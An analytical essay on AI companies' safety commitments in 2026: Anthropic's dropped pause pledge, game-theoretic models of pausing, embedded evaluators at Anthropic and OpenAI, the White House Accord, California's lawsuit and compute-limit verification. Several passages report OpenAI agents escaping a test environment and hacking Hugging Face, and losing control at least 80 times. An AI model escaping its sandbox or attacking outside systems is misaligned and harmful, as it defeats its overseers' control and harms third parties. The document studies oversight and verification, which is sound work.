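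Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a better reason for dropping the pledge altogether. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding otherwise could force the company to pause. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. Still, a company is poorly placed to assess its own models fairly when one of the possible results could force it to pause.

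Suppose outsiders think there is a 40% chance that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, and the company never reports a false crossing. If it faces no penalty for reporting a real crossing, it reports 90% of them, so when it reports nothing, the chance that the model has crossed falls to about 6%. If a penalty leads it to report only half of real crossings, the chance falls only to 25%. Removing the penalty for an honest answer could therefore make Anthropic's risk reports more informative.

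Version 3.0 doesn't remove all of that pressure. Its first two competitor clauses apply only to a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic decides whether it has such a model, and saying so could oblige it to delay. In July 2026, it revised the research threshold that this definition mirrors. Steady overall progress now doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI systems. That aim is sensible, but the company still sets the threshold and benefits from setting it higher.

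### Did the pledge ever bind Anthropic?

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024. They wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power who won't tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

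The critics are right that nobody ever saw the pledge stop a valuable model, but they go too far if they mean that it had no effect. Anthropic says that, to meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons and had them running by May 2025. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. If its account is accurate, the pledge changed Anthropic's behaviour while the burden was bearable, and the company withdrew the pledge before the burden became severe.

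Whether the withdrawal was a defection depends on the terms of the promise. The 2023 policy allowed changes if the board approved them after consulting the Trust and the company published them before they took effect. Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect, so the public had no advance warning. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Anthropic provides a marked-up comparison with the previous version for most of its later updates, but not for this one. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up comparison might have been unreadable, but without one, readers had to compare the two texts themselves to find what had been removed.

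Rivals had little standing to complain, since Anthropic had never made the pledge jointly with them. Employees, customers and the public have a better case. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. This matters under Scanlon's principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created, regardless of what a footnote allowed. Anthropic had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that promise.

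California's SB 53 didn't protect the pause pledge either. Anthropic had complied with the law through a separate, thinner framework, so it could drop the pledge less than two months after the law took effect without changing its obligations under it. If Anthropic had used its full policy to comply, it would have been legally bound to follow the pledge for as long as the pledge remained in place.

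Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic chose the best of three options when it openly admitted that it would not pause alone. It could instead have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. But they think it could have made more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability.

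### When pausing pays

A simple game shows when a company should pause. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including money and safety.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 7 | 4 |

If the company thinks that its rival will pause with probability p, pausing gives it 10p on average, and racing gives it 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Pausing pays at least as well when

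10p ≥ 4 + 3p, or p ≥ 4/7.

The company should pause if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will. Economists call this an assurance game because each side wants to cooperate and needs only to be confident that the other will.

If the payoff from racing alone is instead 12, because the company could take most of the market while its rival waits, the average payoff from racing rises to 4 + 8p. Pausing would do as well as racing only if p were at least 2, which is impossible. The company should therefore race whatever its rival does, although both companies would prefer pausing together, for 10 each, to racing together, for 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the public goods game.

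In the assurance game, a joint pause is harder to reach when there are more rivals. If a single rival that keeps racing is enough to spoil the pause, a company with four rivals must be at least 57% sure that all four will pause before it is worth pausing itself. If the rivals decide independently, the company must be about 87% sure of each.

A public pledge can help in either game, because breaking it damages the company's reputation. If that damage lowers the company's payoff by c, the company does at least as well by pausing when p ≥ (4 − c)/7 in the first game and p ≥ (4 − c)/2 in the second.

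| Cost of breaking the pledge | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 7 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | pausing never pays |
| 2 | 29% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

A pledge could thus support a pause even in the prisoner's dilemma if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. Such a pledge would also reassure the rival, who could see that the company would lose by breaking it. Both effects disappear if the company can rewrite the pledge with little penalty. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If rivals thought so too, removing the old pledge took away little reassurance.

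### Which game are the companies playing?

Companies' statements can't settle whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each company does better if its rival pauses, so each has a reason to say it would gladly pause if others did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. They would say this sincerely in an assurance game, but they would also have reason to say it in a prisoner's dilemma.

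Some evidence supports the assurance game. Anthropic's new policy commits it to match its rivals' safeguards if all of them have strong ones, even if it has to delay development. Cooperation would also save money, because under the industry-wide measures that Anthropic recommends, a company would have to protect its models against theft by outsiders but not by rivals that had joined a credible safety arrangement. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, though publishing a framework demands much less of a company than pausing does.

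Karnofsky, on the other hand, believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Their payoff from racing alone would be something like 12. If Anthropic's own payoff from racing alone is 7, the two sides have different incentives. The rival races whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic expects this and races too, and both end up with 4.

This mixed game probably fits the evidence best, since one company determined to race is enough to produce it and at least a few AI companies show little interest in caution. It is also the version most flattering to Anthropic, because it puts the blame on other companies. No frontier company has held back a major model for long while its rivals did the same, so nobody knows how Anthropic or any other company would respond to real restraint by its rivals.

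The clause that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead is a better test. A company that is well ahead loses less by pausing alone. If its payoff from pausing alone were 5 instead of 0, pausing would be the better choice in the first game whatever the rival did. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that if Anthropic, while in the lead, doesn't follow the rules it recommends to everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

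### Do competitor clauses reassure rivals?

A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one that nobody believes. If each company could see at once whether the other was pausing and change course immediately, each could safely promise to pause as long as the other did. Neither would risk ending up with 0 or be able to collect 12, because each would start racing as soon as the other did.

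But the outcome depends heavily on what each company does while it is unsure about the other. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead. If both companies in the game follow the old rule, both begin by pausing, neither sees a reason to end the pause, and each gets 10. If both follow the new rule, each races while it waits for evidence that the other is careful, and each gets 4 even though both have kept their word.

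The new rule also requires "strong evidence" that rivals' safeguards are adequate. In the first game, a company should pause once it is 57% confident, and few people would call that strong evidence. A company that waits until it is 90% confident will keep racing in many situations where it would do better to pause.

The old rule has the opposite weakness, because a false alarm can end a pause that both sides want. If each company has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards, there is a 47% chance that at least one will make this mistake within three years. Such mistakes are likely. Wang and colleagues found that companies publish little about their security, so a rival that guards its models well without saying so can look much like one that hardly guards them.

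A clause of the old kind can therefore encourage a company to be the first to lower its safeguards, particularly if it can use the clause without telling anyone. The clause would be safer if the company had to name the rival's missing safeguard, publish its evidence and give the rival time to answer before lowering its own. Anthropic's new duty to explain its comparisons partly meets these conditions, but the company can give its explanation after it has decided and can remove sensitive details from the public report.

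Anthropic's promise to adopt rivals' better safeguards when they cost about the same lets competitors raise its standards. If several companies made the same promise, one good idea could spread through the industry. But the promise doesn't cover expensive improvements, which the pause pledge was meant for.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute found other companies retreating from their pause pledges, but those companies weren't necessarily following Anthropic. They face the same commercial pressure and might have made the same decision without Anthropic's example.

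### Seeing a pause from outside

Even if a company did pause, outsiders would find it hard to tell. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that business partners would keep their access to existing models during a pause, so customers would have noticed only a longer wait for the next model, which technical trouble or a chip shortage could also cause. A rival deciding whether to pause as well would have to rely on Anthropic's word.

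The current policy gives outsiders a little more information. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one.

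Anthropic's employees see more than outsiders do, and they can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance had to receive the complete risk reports. Anthropic then changed the requirement to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some details. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with few omissions.

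An outside reviewer receives an almost complete risk report, may ask questions about it and can publish criticism without Anthropic's approval. But the policy gives the reviewer no right to inspect the training records or models behind the report. If Anthropic reported that it had stopped a training run, the reviewer could check whether the report was consistent, but would have to rely on the company's statement that the run had stopped.

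## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator working inside an AI company could check whether a training run had stopped. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November, both companies had announced how they would carry out the promise.

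Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models, and METR has tested both companies' models for years. An embedded evaluator can also look at how a company trains its models and what those models do inside the company before release.

Such access would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

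### What each company opened up

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. The news outlet CNA reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic described this access as broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

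| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – |
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems opened | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs |
| Talking to employees | – | Pre-approved employees, and others once OpenAI has been told | – |
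| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Possible redactions | Areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

A dash marks a point that CNA's report or Transluce's announcement doesn't cover.

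Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims are worth testing because an outsider with the right records could show that one of them is false.

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

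Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

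METR's role at OpenAI is less settled. OpenAI says it "intends" to have METR look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. METR would set its own priorities within the access the two agree on. They have also "preliminarily agreed" on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy is an odd choice of outside assessor.

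### Does OpenAI's pilot meet its pledge?

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the four evaluators in the pilot, says its access is not comparable to that.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who suspects a breach may well decide not to approach the team.

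OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

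OpenAI is right that nobody has settled how embedded evaluation should work, and starting with a few narrow questions is reasonable. But Altman's promise can be measured against what OpenAI's employees can see and whom they can talk to, both of which OpenAI knows. Evaluators also have a standard for reporting their working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken its promise. NPR's account of the pledge gives no deadline, and if there was none, OpenAI can still keep the promise in 2027. For now, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will deliver late or has decided never to deliver.

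Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires an external auditor or evaluator, which is much less than employee-like access. If OpenAI now treats the accord as all it has to do, it has weakened the pledge.

Anthropic's example probably helped, since Altman made his promise in response to it. But OpenAI then offered less than Anthropic had, much as most students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiments only partly matched what others gave.

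### The limits at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic itself describes METR's access as comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the redactions as limited. The list of what it can redact includes "certain model architecture details", which could mean a few trade secrets or much of the evidence about how a model was trained.

Six people can read only a small part of what a large AI company produces. Suppose a training run leaves 10,000 records of a model's behaviour, and 20 of them show it breaking rules. If the team reads 500 records at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and if it reads 1,000, the chance is 88%. But if the company chooses the records, even a much larger team may find nothing. Being free to choose what to read therefore matters more than having extra staff, and Anthropic's terms look better than OpenAI's on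 this point.

Both companies also chose their own evaluators. Amodei's September essay singled out METR as a suitable one, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, which supports its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Evaluators can hardly study the most advanced models without the companies' cooperation, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

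So far, this dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR embedded access five months later.

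If METR's assessments at OpenAI go ahead, it will work inside both companies. Its staff could learn at one company what to look for at the other. But if METR's methods miss some kind of problem, they will probably miss it at both.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

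Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

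The main evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and Infobae reports METR's rough estimate as 80%. The models mainly assisted human researchers rather than working alone.

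In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code much faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Its staff disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The index may exaggerate the change because it covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

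Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. This isn't defection, because he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and the promise he made for Anthropic alone was about evaluators. But it shows that outsiders can infer little about whether a company is holding back from its calls for restraint.

In the assessment, METR also tested Anthropic's disclosures by comparing the public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. ETV Bharat reports that METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Scoring companies from their public documents could not have revealed this.

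Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Based on the assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, she said that the company seems to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. If she is right, the policy's clauses on delaying development could apply, since they cover a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

METR's estimate of a doubling appears to match the policy's criterion, but the match is uncertain. The policy compares progress with its pace in 2018–2024, whereas METR used a later period that may have been slow. The policy also concerns what the AI itself can do. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and the causes are additive, a 1.9-fold pace would be only about 1.7-fold from AI alone, and a 3-fold pace, the top of METR's range, would be 2.6-fold.

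The decision is Anthropic's, but the company will find it harder to avoid the question now that METR's findings are public. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company measures up to the policy.

### Evidence that the public can't see

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

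McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible but hard to separate, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would remove the same pages.

Much like the NATO allies who couldn't examine the American evidence on Russia's missile, readers have to judge how reliable METR is. METR's conclusions are more credible because Anthropic had little to gain from them while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and because McCandlish said many of them matched his own.

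One solution is to give the full evidence to somebody who can check it and keep it secret. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though that committee is part of the company under review. Mowshowitz favours a more independent reader and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

As Anthropic describes them, the embedded programme's terms are better than the November assessment's because they restrict redactions to certain areas. The first report from the six embedded evaluators will show whether the terms differ in practice.

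### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot, six executives signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

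- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

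The layers resemble those that large companies use to check their accounts. They work best if each has its own source of information. An external auditor who sees only what the internal team has prepared will probably miss whatever that team missed, and the board committee will then miss it too.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its full title includes the words "Joint Commitment". The six companies signed it together and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, whereas the companies at Seoul made their promises to governments and the public. If the accord is a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense and xAI never hired an auditor, Google would have standing to complain. It might not do so, since a company that complains invites questions about its own record.

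Several other executives attended the White House meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments. They can't defect from an accord they didn't sign, but they may benefit from any public trust it creates without paying for an auditor.

The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed on two dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither had passed by 4 December.

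| Date | What the companies agreed to do | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | If the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | From the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | If the company publishes the standards |
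| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance | If the company reports the meeting |

Only the announcement has to be public, so if a company says nothing about the other steps, outsiders can't tell whether it met the date. The last commitment is also weaker than the others, because the companies promised only to aim for the meeting.

Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators they could cite, although an evaluator who studies one part of a company's work for six weeks is not a regular auditor. The September pledges don't cover the other four signatories, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. CNA reports only the shared dates, so its account doesn't show what those four have put in place.

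The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and that Huang disagreed with it. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. These statements don't commit the companies to anything beyond the accord, and the year-end announcements will be the first evidence of whether the companies are acting on it.

### Employees as witnesses

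Employees may notice a breach that no evaluator has thought to look for. Von Arx told NPR that interviewing employees helps evaluators find their own blind spots. Many employees are also worried. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

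The researchers deny this account. Balesni said he never shared the company's intellectual property and that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

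Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had previously needed that access for her work, and the IT department hadn't removed it when she asked.

In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. In an internal memo that it shared with NPR, OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

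Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and it may have evidence it can't publish without harming the people involved. The researchers may also have broken a rule, in a way that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI hasn't done so so far, and it included METR in its November pilot.

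The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified, because people who don't know the reasons may assume the worst. Suppose 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 92%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 39%. When only three people know, the same cut lowers the chance of a report from 14% to 3%. Employees are therefore a good safeguard against breaches that many people know about, but only if most of them aren't afraid.

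Legal protection can reduce that fear. California's SB 53 prohibits AI companies from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who tells METR about a breach would probably have to rely on another law, or on the evaluator's contract with the company, for protection.

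Evaluators could learn more if a company promised in its contract with them that any employee may speak to them privately and that it won't punish anyone for what they say. Apollo's terms do the opposite for employees who aren't on the approved list.

### California's lawsuit

A state can demand documents that a company would not voluntarily show an evaluator. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and later that month subpoenaed OpenAI, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November, the day it signed its agreements with the four evaluators.

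Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). In the suit, California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both types of claim could be made against a company in any industry.

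Part of the case concerns broken promises. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If a court agrees that those assurances were deceptive, companies could face penalties for breaking safety promises that no AI law required them to make. That would deter false promises but, like SB 53, might also lead companies to promise less.

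OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

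According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered the subpoena with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

Engadget reports that Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

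A judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and penalise it for refusing, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a lawsuit of this size may take years, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the models at issue several times before the court rules.

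## Checking a limit on AI training between states

California can subpoena OpenAI's records, but no court can order the United States or China to open its data centres. If the two countries agreed to limit AI, they would also have to agree on how to check each other. Researchers often propose a rule that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement. Four of them limit the number of operations in a training run. Aaron Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and both Antony Aguirre and Andrea Miotti and colleagues at 10^27. Training the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The lowest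 limit would have banned those models, while the highest would allow training runs about a hundred times as large.

MIRI's *Summary* of the research on verification acknowledges that training compute is a useful but imperfect guide to what a model can do. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone.) The main advantage of using compute is that it comes from chips, which inspectors can count.

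### Counting the chips

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most goods because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Other inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to check that none left.

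In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that such inspections could start immediately if states let the inspectors in. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing the register with customs and banking records as well. If a region imports far more chips than its declared data centres need, some of the chips may have gone to an undeclared data centre.

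China may become harder to check this way if it makes more of its own chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, inspectors will eventually need access to Chinese chip factories as well as TSMC's.

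Chips that companies have already sold are also hard to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that hold the chips for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

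Chips could also help to prove where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that times how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering late, but it can't answer faster than light allows. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret identifying key, because another machine can then answer in its place. MIRI says that current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

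### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors don't have to visit every data centre. Suppose that a state has registered N sites, b of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is

1 − C(N − b, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites out of N. With 200 sites, 4 in breach and 50 visits, this is

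1 − (150 × 149 × 148 × 147) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 69%.

The fraction is the chance that all four sites are among the 150 that nobody visits.

| Sites in breach, out of 200 | 50 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 75% |
| 4 | 69% | 94% |
| 8 | 90% | over 99% |

Random visits are least likely to catch a state that concentrates its breach at one site. Inspectors can visit every very large site and sample only the smaller ones. They can also draw a new sample each year. If the same four sites stay in breach, 50 visits a year give a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them within two years, though two years may be too late.

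The formula assumes that every site is on the register and that inspectors recognise a breach when they see one. If they recognise only 80% of breaches, the chance of catching at least one of the four sites falls from 69% to 59%.

### Accounting for what the chips did

A state may own 10,000 chips legally and use them for a banned training run, so inspectors also need to know what the chips did. The size of a run is

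operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. A speed of 10^15 operations a second is about that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. If 10,000 such chips run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

The same formula gives the time that a state would need to reach each proposed limit.

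| Chips | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
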